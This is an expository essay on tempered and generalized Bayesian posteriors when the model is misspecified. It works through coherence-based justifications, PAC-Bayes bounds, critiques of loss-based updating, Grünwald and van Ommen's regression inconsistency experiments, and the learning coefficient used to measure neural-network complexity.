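# Tempered and generalized Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong, and what they imply for complexity claims about neural networks

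## Updating with a wrong model, and what an exponent on the likelihood changes

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data by reweighting hypotheses. It starts from a model, meaning a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter w, and from a prior φ(w), a distribution over w that records how plausible each value seemed before the data came in. The likelihood p(y | w) is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that the distribution with parameter w gave to the data y. Multiply the prior by the likelihood, rescale so that everything adds up to 1, and the result is the posterior:

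posterior(w) = φ(w) · p(y | w) / ∫ φ(v) · p(y | v) dv

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability as long as the data came from some distribution in the model family, which is rarely the case. Since about 1990, statisticians and machine-learning theorists have studied a modified rule that raises the likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the prior. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that researchers now use to measure how complex a trained neural network is, also uses this modified rule. The two groups of researchers write nearly the same formula, but they may not mean the same thing by it.

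### What it means for a model to be wrong

A model is well specified if some value of w reproduces the distribution that generated the data; the truth is then said to be realizable. Otherwise, the model is misspecified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, contrasts misspecification with a poor choice of prior. In a model with finitely many parameters, a poor prior loses its influence as data accumulate, whereas a wrong model generally stays wrong however much data one collects.

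The usual measure for comparing wrong distributions is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability or density that a distribution gave to what was observed. With natural logarithms, an event given probability 1/2 has a log-loss of 0.69, and one given probability 1/100 has a log-loss of 4.6. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution from the truth is the extra log-loss, averaged over data from the truth, of predicting with that distribution instead of with the truth. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The KL-optimal distribution is the member of the model with the smallest KL divergence, and so the smallest expected log-loss. It is the truth if the model is well-specified, and otherwise only the least bad member by this particular measure.

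Whether the KL-optimal distribution is desirable depends on its use. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that in linear regression it also gives the best squared-error predictions in the model. But log-loss grows without limit as the predicted probability goes to zero, so a few outlying observations can move the KL-optimal parameter a long way, as Jewson points out. The KL-optimal distribution is still the natural target for likelihood-based methods. Under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates around it as the sample grows, though Grünwald and van Ommen found simple regression problems in which the posterior appears to move towards increasingly complex distributions instead.

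### The exponent

The power posterior, also called the tempered or fractional posterior, is

φ(w) · p(y | w)^η / ∫ φ(v) · p(y | v)^η dv

for some exponent η ≥ 0. Statisticians usually call η the learning rate. In machine learning that phrase means the step size of training, so "exponent" is the safer word.

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally plausible and the data are 16 times as probable under one as under the other. Ordinary updating, with exponent η = 1, gives posterior odds of 16 to 1. An exponent of 1/2 gives 4 to 1, and an exponent of 2 gives 256 to 1. At η = 0 the odds stay even because the posterior is just the prior. The posterior is therefore more spread out than under Bayes' rule when η is below 1, and more concentrated when η is above 1. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) notes that when η is very large, the posterior concentrates around the maximum likelihood estimate, the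 parameter value that fits the data best.

Tempering the likelihood can also be written as a change to the prior. *Empirical Bayes inference in sparse high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2023) observes that the likelihood to the power η times the prior equals the full likelihood times a modified prior, which is the original prior divided by the likelihood to the power 1 − η. When η is below 1, the modified prior downweights parameter values that fit the data well. It therefore depends on the data, which an ordinary prior does not.

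The generalized posterior, or Gibbs posterior, goes a step further and drops the likelihood. It takes any loss ℓ(w, yᵢ) that scores parameter w on observation yᵢ, and weights each w by

φ(w) · exp(−η · [ℓ(w, y₁) + … + ℓ(w, yₙ)]).

When the loss is log-loss, this is the power posterior again. Other losses are useful when the quantity of interest does not belong to any natural model of the data. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives an example from medical statistics, the cutoff on a diagnostic scale that best separates patients who say a treatment helped them from patients who say it did not. A cutoff can be scored by the number of patients it misclassifies, without modelling the data's distribution. But the exponent η must then be chosen, because this loss has no fixed scale. Log-loss has one because probabilities must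 add up to 1, but a count of misclassified patients could just as well be doubled. Doubling it leaves the best cutoff unchanged and sharpens the posterior around it, exactly as doubling η would.

### An example where one exponent is right

Suppose we model n independent observations as normal with unknown mean w and variance 1, written N(w, 1), and use a flat prior, which gives every w the same weight. The observations actually come from N(0, 4), so their standard deviation is twice the model's.

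The expected log-loss of w is ½ log 2π + (4 + w²)/2. This is smallest at w = 0, so the KL-optimal distribution in the model is N(0, 1). It has the right mean but the wrong spread, and its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.81, the minimum for this model.

As a function of w, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(w − ȳ)²/2), where ȳ is the sample mean. With a flat prior, the posterior is therefore normal, centred on ȳ with variance 1/n. However, the mean of n draws from N(0, 4) has variance 4/n across samples. With 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, while ȳ typically differs from the true mean by about 0.2. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true mean in about 67% of samples. Collecting more data does not help, because both variances shrink at the same rate.

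Raising the likelihood to the power η makes the posterior proportional to exp(−ηn(w − ȳ)²/2), with variance 1/(ηn). This variance equals 4/n when η = 1/4, and the 95% interval then has 95% coverage.

Here the exponent changes the width of the posterior but not its centre. η and n enter the formula only as the product ηn, so tempering acts as a change of sample size from n to ηn. For example, an exponent of 1/4 on 100 observations yields exactly the posterior that 25 observations with the same mean would yield at full weight. This equivalence also holds with an informative prior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's formulas for linear regression with a known variance, η multiplies the terms that come from the data but not those that come from the prior.

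In this example, though, the exponent happens to turn the wrong model into the right one, because N(w, 1) raised to the power 1/4 has the same shape, as a function of w, as N(w, 4). More generally, Wu and Martin show that if the model's fixed variance is σ² and the true variance is σ*², the matching exponent is (σ/σ*)². They also report work showing that any exponent up to this ratio gives fast convergence to the best parameter, while intervals with exactly the advertised coverage need an exponent equal to the ratio. An analyst who knew the ratio could have used the right variance instead.

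The matching exponent can also be above 1. If the truth were N(0, 1/4), the data would be less variable than under the model, the ordinary posterior would be too wide, and the matching exponent would be 4. *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (Holmes and Walker, 2017) proposes a rule for setting η that moves it in the same directions. Holmes and Walker tested the rule on 1,000 counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, using a Poisson model, in which mean and variance must be equal. The rule gave an exponent below 1. It gives an exponent above 1 for counts that are less variable than a Poisson model implies.

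To predict the next observation, we average N(w, 1) over the posterior, which gives a normal distribution with variance 1 + 1/(ηn). With 100 observations, this variance is 1.01 at η = 1 and 1.04 at η = 1/4, while the real variance is 4. Lowering η to 1/4 therefore corrects the uncertainty about w but barely changes the forecast, whose error comes from the model's fixed variance. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves more generally that in moderate-to-large samples, once the posterior has concentrated, the choice of exponent has no meaningful effect on predictions. The condition matters because with some wrong models the posterior does not concentrate where it should.

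### Free energy and the volume of good parameters

The denominator in Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior. It is also the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives the data, averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy, a term from physics, and Bayesian model selection means choosing the model with the lowest free energy. By the chain rule of probability, the free energy also equals the total log-loss from predicting the observations one at a time, each from those before it.

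For N(w, 1) with a smooth prior the free energy is easy to approximate. The integral of exp(−n(w − ȳ)²/2) against the prior is about φ(ȳ)·√(2π/n), so the free energy is the log-loss of the best-fitting parameter on the whole sample, plus ½ log n, plus a constant. More generally,

free energy ≈ n · (average log-loss of the best parameter) + λ · log n

where λ is the learning coefficient. The left-hand term rewards fit and the right-hand term charges for complexity. With d parameters and a well-behaved model, λ is d/2, which is the familiar penalty of half the parameter count times log n.

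A model is well-behaved, or regular, if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. Fisher information measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameter changes, and positive definite means that a small change in any direction has a first-order effect. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks fail both. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different parameters but the same function, and when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, changing its incoming weights has no effect. For singular models, λ is usually below d/2, sometimes far below.

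*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains λ in terms of the volume of parameter space around a minimum of the expected loss where the loss is within ε of that minimum. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², this region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε. If the excess loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross with long thin arms along the two axes, because the excess loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Its area shrinks only as ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient λ is the exponent on ε, so it is 1 for the disc and 1/4 for the cross, although both examples have two parameters.

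When ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, and the cross covers about 19%. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters each time an already small tolerance is halved. This is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the cross.

A rough argument connects volume to free energy. With n observations, the posterior exponentially reduces the weight of any parameter whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, so it keeps roughly the parameters within ε = 1/n of the minimum. Their share of the prior is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that share is λ log n. An exponent η on the likelihood changes the tolerance from 1/n to 1/(ηn), which is equivalent to changing the sample size from n to ηn, as in the normal example. A lower exponent therefore includes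 parameters that fit worse. The shape of the loss determines how quickly the volume grows as the tolerance increases, and λ measures this rate.

The coefficient can be defined over the whole parameter space or around one minimum. The second version, called the local learning coefficient, is the relevant one for a particular trained network. Lau and colleagues call it a complexity relative to the model. It measures how precisely one must set this network's parameters to get this behaviour, and the same behaviour could have a different value in a different architecture.

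### Where the exponent came from

Several researchers introduced the exponent independently, mostly for reasons other than a wrong model. In 1990 Vladimir Vovk, studying sequential prediction, gave each competing predictor a weight proportional to its prior weight times exp(−η × its cumulative loss). With log-loss and η = 1, this is the Bayesian posterior, as *Relative Loss Bounds for On-line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family* (2013) notes. In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover analysed a method that picks the hypothesis with the shortest combined description of itself and the data. They multiplied the length of the hypothesis's description by a factor above 1, which has the same effect as an exponent below 1 on the likelihood. Walker and Hjort showed in 2001 that for a well-specified model, any η below 1 guarantees convergence to the truth under weaker conditions on the prior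 than η = 1 requires. Wu and Martin's intuitive explanation is that slightly discounting the likelihood stops the posterior from tracking the data too closely.

*From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (Zhang, 2006) constructs an example in which the posterior at exactly η = 1 can favor a wrong distribution even though the model is well specified. The true distribution is uniform over a huge set of outcomes and has prior probability 1/4. The remaining 3/4 is split evenly among 2ⁿ alternatives, each uniform over a random half of the outcomes. An alternative whose half contains all n observations gives them 2ⁿ times the probability that the true distribution does. This is rare for any one alternative, but with 2ⁿ of them it often happens for at least one. That alternative's prior probability is smaller than the true distribution's by a factor of 2ⁿ/3, so its posterior probability is three times as large.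 At η = 1/2 its likelihood advantage falls to 2^(n/2), and the posterior strongly favors the true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen date the first link between the exponent and misspecification to work by Grünwald in 2011 and 2012.

### Four views of its purpose

People who use the exponent now disagree about what it is for. Holmes and Walker treat it as a weight, because once the model is wrong, log-likelihood is simply a loss, and a coherent update has to balance that loss against the prior at some rate, which need not be 1. Grünwald and van Ommen treat it as a repair, needed when the ordinary posterior settles on distributions that are bad and too complex. The repair may be inadequate. Jewson notes that a single number cannot in general correct the posterior's spread for every parameter at once, and in Wu and Martin's logistic regression experiments, none of the four methods they compared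 for choosing η corrected the intervals when the model was badly wrong. Singular learning theorists use the exponent for measurement rather than to fix inference. Lau and colleagues call it an inverse temperature, β, and set it to 1/log n because the average loss under the tempered posterior then yields an estimate of λ.

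## The case that a loss-based posterior is a rational update of belief

Holmes and Walker could treat the exponent as a weight because of an argument they had published a year earlier with Pier Giovanni Bissiri (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016). A prior over w normally expresses beliefs about which distribution in the model is the true one. If the analyst already knows that none of them is, those beliefs seem to have no subject. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* instead takes the prior to express beliefs about the parameter value w* that minimizes the expected loss ℓ(w, Y), where the observation Y comes from an unknown distribution that need not belong to any model.

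Bissiri and colleagues first consider the population median, the value of w that minimizes the expected absolute error |w − Y|. A population has a median even if no one can write down its distribution. A person can hold beliefs about the median before seeing data, and data are evidence about it. Bissiri and colleagues conclude that some rule for revising those beliefs must exist, and they set out to find its form.

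### Deriving the update

They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. The options are all the distributions q over w, and once data y have arrived each option has a cost:

cost(q) = ∫ ℓ(w, y) q(w) dw + D(q, φ)

The first term is the loss averaged over q. The second is a divergence that measures how far q is from the prior φ. Bissiri and colleagues add the two because they regard the prior and the data as independent pieces of information. Minimizing only the first term would put all the weight on the best-fitting parameter, while minimizing only the second would leave the prior unchanged.

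The form of D follows from a requirement called coherence. If an analyst updates on y₁ and then uses the result as the prior for an update on y₂, the final posterior should be the same as from a single update on the combined loss ℓ(w, y₁) + ℓ(w, y₂).

Many reasonable-looking divergences fail this test. Suppose two parameter values have equal prior probability, and each of two observations gives the first value a loss lower by 1 than the second. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, the average over the prior of (q/φ − 1)². Minimizing expected loss plus D one observation at a time raises the probability of the first value from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.742, whereas a single update on both observations gives 0.75. With the KL divergence, the average over q of log(q/φ), the probability rises to 0.731 and then to 0.881, and a single update also gives 0.881.

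Bissiri and Walker (2011), in *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non–stochastic information*, prove that within a broad family only the KL divergence passes. The family contains every divergence that averages g(q/φ) over the prior for some convex function g. The chi-squared divergence has g(x) = (x − 1)², and KL has g(x) = x log x. If the first observation multiplies the probability of some value by a, and the second multiplies it by b, the joint update has to multiply it by ab. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero at each stage then leads to

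g′(ab) = g′(a) + g′(b) − g′(1)

for all positive a and b. Logarithms turn products into sums, and no other continuous function does so, apart from multiples of the logarithm. So g′ is a logarithm times some positive constant k, plus a constant that has no effect, and D is k times the KL divergence.

Requiring agreement with Bayes' rule would not have been enough to reach this result. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies agents who adopt the belief closest to their prior among those that fit what they have learned. A divergence measures closeness. Every divergence in the same family reproduces Bayes' rule when agents learn only that some event occurred, but agents with different divergences can disagree when the information is more complicated.

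With D as the KL divergence and k = 1, the best q takes one line to find. Write Z for ∫ φ(w) exp(−ℓ(w, y)) dw. Then

cost(q) = KL(q, φ·exp(−ℓ)/Z) − log Z

Only the first term depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q(w) = φ(w)·exp(−ℓ(w, y))/Z, which is the generalized posterior with η = 1. This posterior therefore gives the lowest value of the objective that any belief can reach. That value is −log Z, which for log-loss is the free energy.

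Bissiri and colleagues give a second derivation that does not assume beliefs minimize an objective function. Besides coherence, it requires that ruling out some parameter values before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards, and that a higher loss means a lower posterior probability. It also requires that a constant loss leaves the prior unchanged and that adding a constant to a loss changes nothing. These five assumptions again give a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−loss).

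### Log-loss, and a median

If ℓ is log-loss, exp(−ℓ) is the likelihood and the update is Bayes' rule. If the model is well specified, w* is the true parameter. If it is misspecified, w* is the parameter of the KL-optimal distribution in the model, and the prior expresses beliefs about which distribution that is. Bissiri and colleagues count it as an advantage that the analyst need not decide which case applies. However, this means that the ordinary posterior at η = 1 is a valid update in their framework even when the model is wrong, as in the previous section's normal example, where the intervals were too narrow. Coherence requires successive updates to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't require the resulting intervals to contain w* at any particular rate.

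In practice, a loss-based posterior lets researchers avoid modelling quantities they don't need to estimate. Bissiri and colleagues analysed survival times for 918 colon-cancer patients with 15,608 genetic measurements each. The usual regression model for such data, Cox's proportional hazards model, multiplies a baseline risk that varies over time by a factor that depends on the patient's genes. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability model for the baseline, even though only the genetic effects are of interest. Bissiri and colleagues instead used a loss that depends only on the order of events, and obtained a posterior for the genetic effects alone.

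Estimating a median shows how the update works. Suppose five lengths, in centimetres, are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 30, the loss is |w − y|, and the prior is flat. The total loss is 31 at w = 4, the sample median, 32 at w = 3 and 33 at w = 6. Relative to w = 4, the posterior density is therefore e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 at 3 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14 at 6. At the sample mean, 9, the total loss is 42 and the relative density is about 0.00002. The interval from 3 to 6 contains 90% of the posterior probability.

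Replacing the 30 with a 7 would hardly change this posterior, because it would lower the total loss by 23 for every w below 7, and that constant cancels when the posterior is normalized. Under the model N(w, 1), the same replacement would move the posterior's centre from 9 to 4.4.

Recording the same lengths in millimetres makes every loss ten times as large and raises the posterior probability that the median lies between 3.5 and 4.5 centimetres from 47% to 99%, even though there is no new information. Log-loss does not have this problem, because a change of units multiplies every density by the same factor, which only adds a constant to the loss.

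### The scale that coherence leaves open

The proof has the same gap, because it yields k times the KL divergence for an unknown positive k. Bissiri and Walker set k to 1 for convenience, arguing that only the ratio of the loss to k matters. This is true, but it means that whoever chooses the units of the loss also chooses k. The second derivation does not fix η either, because the prior times exp(−ηℓ) satisfies all five assumptions for every positive η. Coherence requires only that η be the same for every observation.

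For coin tosses, Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian Learning from Bernoulli Observations*, argue for a particular multiplier M on the loss. They first use the posterior's variance in large samples to show that the loss should be M times log-loss. To fix M, they imagine someone who keeps using a wrong heads probability for n tosses. This person's expected loss from doing so is n times a KL divergence, and since the penalty for departing from the prior is also a KL divergence, they set M = 1. The argument assumes that a unit of predictive loss should count the same as a unit of departure from the prior, which is the point at issue. It also has little bearing on wrong models, because the model includes every possible heads probability and so cannot be wrong about independent tosses of one coin.

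The 2016 paper offers five ways to set η and recommends none over the others. The simplest is to choose it by judgement. Another treats the prior as worth one piece of information, and sets η so that η times the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior. The prior's loss at w is the log of the ratio of its peak density to its density at w. In the normal example with a normal prior, the prior's expected loss is 1/2. The expected loss from an observation, after subtracting the constant part of the log-loss, is half the true variance, or 2. So η = 1/4, the value that gave correct coverage. This calculation uses the true variance, which the analyst has to supply or estimate.

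For the median, the same rule removes the dependence on units but makes the posterior sensitive to the outlier again. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, estimates the expected loss per observation by dividing the total loss at the best-fitting parameter by n − 1 when there is one parameter. For the five lengths this is 31/4 = 7.75, so with a broad normal prior η is 0.5/7.75, or about 0.065. If the largest length were 7 instead of 30, η would be 0.25. The outlier barely affects the shape of the posterior at a fixed exponent, but it cuts the exponent by almost three quarters. The published version estimates the expected loss by leaving out one observation at a time, and the outlier dominates that estimate as well.

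A third proposal treats η as unknown, gives it a prior, and multiplies the posterior by η^ξ. This requires choosing ξ instead of η, though Bissiri and colleagues expect the result to be less sensitive to ξ than to η. For absolute loss, setting ξ = n gives the Bayesian posterior under a Laplace (two-sided exponential) likelihood with unknown spread, so learning η from the data brings back the likelihood that the method was meant to avoid.

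The fourth method sets η from the posterior, either by matching its intervals to confidence intervals or by asking the analyst for a single judgement. The data change the log odds between two parameters by η times the difference in their losses, so an analyst can fix η by saying how far some imagined data set should shift the odds. Bissiri and colleagues used this approach to cluster 16 southern US states by their Republican vote share in 18 presidential elections. Two versions of the judgement gave η values of 0.0036 and 0.0012. They call this quite stable, but dividing η by three turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into 10 to 1.

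The last option works when the prior has the same form as the loss, φ(w) ∝ exp(−λℓ(w, μ)), as if μ were an earlier observation with weight λ. If the analyst considers the prior worth m observations, each real observation gets weight η = λ/m.

All five need a judgement, a belief about the data, or a desired property of the posterior, none of which coherence provides. Bissiri and colleagues thought log-loss needed no calibration even when the model is wrong. A year later, Holmes and Walker instead described the exponent as a free parameter that misspecification introduces. Their rule for estimating η from data, and others like it, belong to the debate over whether any single exponent can repair a wrong model.

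### The same formula from a bound on error

PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory whose name comes from "probably approximately correct", arrives at the generalized posterior without any reference to rational belief. It considers a predictor that draws w at random from q and bounds its expected loss on new data. For independent observations and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every q at once,

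expected loss ≤ average loss on the sample + [KL(q, φ) + log(1/δ)]/(ηn) + η/8

where φ and η are fixed before the data arrive. Minimizing the right-hand side over q means minimizing η times the total loss plus the KL divergence, and the solution is the generalized posterior. The bound holds for any φ, including one that nobody believes.

A small η increases the penalty for departing from the prior, and a large η increases the last term. If the bracket is about 5, the value that minimizes the bound is 0.2 for 1,000 observations and 0.02 for 100,000. Choosing η this way suits a bound but violates coherence, because an analyst who had updated on the first 1,000 observations at 0.2 would have to go back and reweight them when the other 99,000 arrived. The inverse temperature 1/log n that singular learning theorists use also changes with the sample size, so updating with it is not coherent in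 Bissiri and colleagues' sense.

Bissiri and colleagues regard PAC-Bayes as complementary to their approach. They find it interesting that a distribution q minimizes an upper bound on error, but they think this gives no reason to adopt q as one's beliefs.

### The objection that it is a rule for decisions

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) doubt that Bissiri and colleagues have given such a reason either. They distinguish two things that statisticians call a posterior. A belief posterior comes from Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which a person's preferences among bets reveal their probabilities, and Bayes' rule is the only update under which plans made before seeing the data still look best afterwards. A decision posterior is a randomized rule for choosing w that someone adopts after seeing the data because it scores well on a stated criterion.

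Their first theorem shows that a generalized posterior is also a Bayesian one exactly when some factor a(y), not depending on w, makes a(y)·exp(−ηℓ(w, y)) a probability distribution over y for every w. Equivalently, the loss must be −(1/η) times the log of some likelihood, plus a term that depends only on the data.

Log-loss qualifies at η = 1, but at other exponents it often does not. For one toss of a coin with heads probability w, the update at η = 1/2 multiplies the prior by √w for heads and √(1 − w) for tails. To turn these into probabilities, we would need constants a and b with a√w + b√(1 − w) = 1 for every w. Setting w = 1 requires a = 1, and w = 0 requires b = 1, but then the sum at w = 1/2 is 1.41, so no likelihood for the toss produces this posterior. The normal model of the previous section is an exception because the exponent only changed its variance.

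Someone who ranks randomized rules by expected utility, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms require, never gains by randomizing. In the median example, always choosing w = 4 gives a total loss of 31, and any distribution that puts weight elsewhere has a higher average loss. A spread-out posterior is optimal only if the person also wants to stay near the prior, and a KL penalty for moving away from the prior is not an expected utility.

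McAlinn and Takanashi then give axioms under which the generalized posterior is the best decision rule:

- Preferences among rules are complete, transitive and continuous.
- Other things equal, a lower expected loss is better.
- Updating in sequence agrees with updating all at once.
- When a problem splits into independent parts, the best rule for the whole combines the best rules for the parts.

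They also assume that the person minimizes expected loss plus 1/η times a divergence in the family that Bissiri and Walker considered. They infer from the last axiom that this divergence must be KL, but that axiom is not enough, because the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, KL(φ, q), also adds up across independent parts. Bissiri and Walker's proof uses the third axiom, coherence, to exclude the reversed version, so both sides of the dispute rely on coherence.

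Adding 1 to the loss on every observation leaves the generalized posterior unchanged, but with 100 observations and η = 1 it divides Z by e¹⁰⁰. Comparing two models by their values of Z can therefore give any answer unless something fixes the zero point of the loss. Subtracting each model's lowest achievable loss removes this ambiguity, but also removes the information about which model fits better. McAlinn and Takanashi describe what remains as a measure of complexity around the best fit, and recommend comparing models by their predictions. In the free-energy approximation, what remains is roughly the λ log n term. Their objection therefore applies to using Z as evidence for a model, and much less to using it to measure complexity.

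### What a defender can answer

One answer is that the theorem uses the wrong test, because it requires only that some likelihood could have produced the posterior, not that the analyst believes that likelihood. Absolute loss passes, because exp(−η|w − y|) has the same integral over y for every w and is the likelihood of a Laplace distribution. The theorem therefore counts Bissiri and colleagues' first example as a belief posterior, although the example's appeal was that it needed no model of the data. The misclassification count used earlier to choose a diagnostic cutoff also passes, because it matches a model in which every patient's answer agrees with the cutoff with the same probability, 1/(1 + e^(−η)). So does the ordinary posterior from a model that everyone knows to be wrong, even though few people would bet on its intervals.

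The objection about randomizing is also weaker than it looks. People who are uncertain about a median don't intend to choose its value at random. The objection does apply to Bissiri and colleagues' first derivation, which scores q by its average loss, as if someone were going to draw w from it, but not to their second, which starts from conditions on the update itself.

The deeper disagreement is over what a rational person must have beliefs about. Savage's theory assumes preferences over bets on everything relevant, including every possible data set. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, reply that nobody has time to work out such beliefs, so any model only approximates what its user would believe after unlimited reflection. They still regard the generalized posterior as a belief, and hold that its user must be prepared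 to offer odds based on it, like any other Bayesian. Bissiri and Walker describe a bettor who has assigned each of six horses a probability of winning, and then it starts to rain. The bettor never considered how probable rain would be given each winner, but can score how much rain handicaps each horse and multiply its probability by e^(−score).

Even if this is right, it establishes less than Bissiri and colleagues wanted. *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019), a philosophical treatment of inference when no hypothesis is true, defends two general updating rules, each reasonable in different contexts, and only one of them includes Bissiri and colleagues' rule as a special case. People who accept their rule can also still disagree without limit. Two of them could share a flat prior, the five lengths and the absolute loss, yet one could give even odds that the median lies between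 3.5 and 4.5 centimetres while the other gives odds of 99 to 1 on the same claim. Both would be coherent, since they differ only in η. The generalized posterior can express a belief about w*, but the argument for the update does not determine the exponent η, which sets how strong that belief should be.

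## How ordinary Bayesian inference can favour ever more complex models

Bissiri and colleagues' axioms do not guarantee that the ordinary posterior becomes accurate about the KL-optimal distribution as data accumulate, though statisticians commonly expect it to. When Grünwald and van Ommen tested this expectation using linear regression on simulated data, the posterior moved to large regressions that predicted badly, although the model contained a small regression that predicted as well as possible.

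### A regression with one false assumption

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y from covariates X₁, X₂ and so on:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

The noise is normal with mean 0 and a variance σ² that doesn't depend on the covariates. Grünwald and van Ommen's model contained one such regression for each number of covariates p from 0 to 50, and from 0 to 100 in a second set of runs. A regression with fewer covariates is a special case of one with more. The posterior gives each p a probability, and Bayesian statisticians usually rely on this to keep out covariates that don't help.

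The prior probability of p was proportional to 1/((p + 2)(log(p + 2))²), which makes four covariates about 42 times as probable as 50. Given σ², each coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ², which carries as much information as one extra observation per coefficient. The prior on σ² was an inverse gamma distribution with shape 1 and scale 1/40. (The journal article prints 40, but the argument for the choice in the supplement gives 1/40.)

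In the correct-model case, the covariates were independent standard normal variables, and Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model case, a fair coin was tossed for each observation. If it landed heads, Y and every covariate were set to 0. Otherwise, the data followed the same equation as before, but with noise variance 1/20.

The average noise variance is 1/40 in both cases, so the KL-optimal distribution is the same. It has four covariates, the right coefficients and σ² = 1/40. It predicts best in squared error, and its σ² correctly gives its expected squared error. The model is wrong only in assuming that the noise is equally large everywhere. The points at zero lie exactly on the true regression function, so one would expect them to be harmless or even helpful.

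### What the posterior did

Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. Ordinary Bayesian inference did very well on every measure when the model was correct and badly on every measure when the model was wrong. With the correct model, raising the maximum number of covariates from 50 to 100 made essentially no difference.

The lowest achievable expected squared error is 0.025. Grünwald and van Ommen report in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that the ordinary posterior's error was about three times as large until roughly 100 observations. Until then, the regression predicted worse than ignoring the covariates and always predicting 0, which would have given an error of 0.045.

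The most probable regression had far more than four covariates, and the posterior settled on four only after about 150 observations. The posterior was also overconfident. Grünwald and van Ommen measured this by dividing the actual expected squared error by the error that the posterior implied. This ratio is 1 for the KL-optimal distribution, but it rose above 1 for the ordinary posterior. With up to 100 covariates instead of 50, the posterior needed a much larger sample to recover.

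A variant with a single input shows the problem more directly. The input S is uniform between −1 and 1, the covariates are polynomials in S, and the true function is 0 everywhere, so the best regression has no covariates. Again, about half the observations are at exactly (0, 0). After 100 observations, the curve that the posterior predicts passes through 0 at S = 0 but swings away from 0 elsewhere. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), ordinary Bayesian inference performed very well on the roughly 50 that remained, which shows that the removed points caused the poor predictions even though they all lie on the true curve.

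Grünwald and van Ommen also fixed p at 50, which gives a Bayesian form of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The ordinary posterior again predicted badly and recovered slowly. This experiment is weaker evidence about wrong models, because a smaller exponent also beat ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. They traced that result to a prior under which coefficients were typically much larger than the true ones.

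### How bad regressions combine into a good forecast

A Bayesian forecast averages the model's members over the posterior, and the resulting mixture need not resemble any of them. A smaller version of the problem has one covariate x and no intercept. Half the time, x = 0 and Y = 0. The other half, x = 1 and Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.05. In the model, Y is normal with mean bx and a variance that does not depend on x. The KL-optimal member has slope b = 0 and variance 0.025, halfway between the true variances.

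A mixture can combine many members that all have variance 0.005 but different slopes. At x = 0 the slope has no effect, so the members all predict the same thing and the mixture has variance 0.005. At x = 1 their predictions differ, which makes the mixture wider. If the slopes are normal with mean 0 and variance 0.045, the mixture's variance at x = 1 is 0.05, the true value. So the mixture's variance increases with the noise, which no single member's variance can do.

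| Forecast | Expected log-loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| KL-optimal member (slope 0, variance 0.025) | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| Best single member with variance 0.005 (slope 0) | 0.77 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of members with variance 0.005, slopes centred on 0 | −0.90 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of members with variance 0.005, slopes centred on 0.3 | −0.65 | 0.070 |

Log-loss can be negative for continuous data because a density can exceed 1. Every member of the first mixture has an expected log-loss of at least 0.77, much worse than the KL-optimal member's −0.43, yet the mixture achieves −0.90. In the second mixture, the slopes have mean 0.3 and variance 0.135. Its predictions at x = 1 are systematically wrong and its squared error is 2.8 times the minimum, but its log-loss is still better than the KL-optimal member's. This is because its predictions at x = 0 are correct and almost certain,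 which lowers the log-loss by more than the errors at x = 1 raise it.

For a single member with variance σ², the two measures are tied together:

expected log-loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

At any fixed σ², a lower log-loss therefore means a lower squared error, and the member with the lowest log-loss overall also has the lowest squared error. The formula does not apply to a mixture whose variance changes with x, so a Bayesian forecast can have an excellent log-loss and a terrible squared error.

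With only one covariate, the posterior would soon concentrate around one slope, and the mixture would collapse to nearly a single member. With 50 covariates and 50 observations, about 25 of which are at zero, the data leave the coefficients largely undetermined. The large regressions' predictions agree at zero and differ elsewhere. In the polynomial variant, Grünwald and van Ommen found that after 50 observations the forecast's variance at S = 0 was far below the KL-optimal value. Elsewhere the forecast's mean was wrong and its variance was on average slightly too small, but these errors increased log-loss by less than the low variance at zero reduced it.

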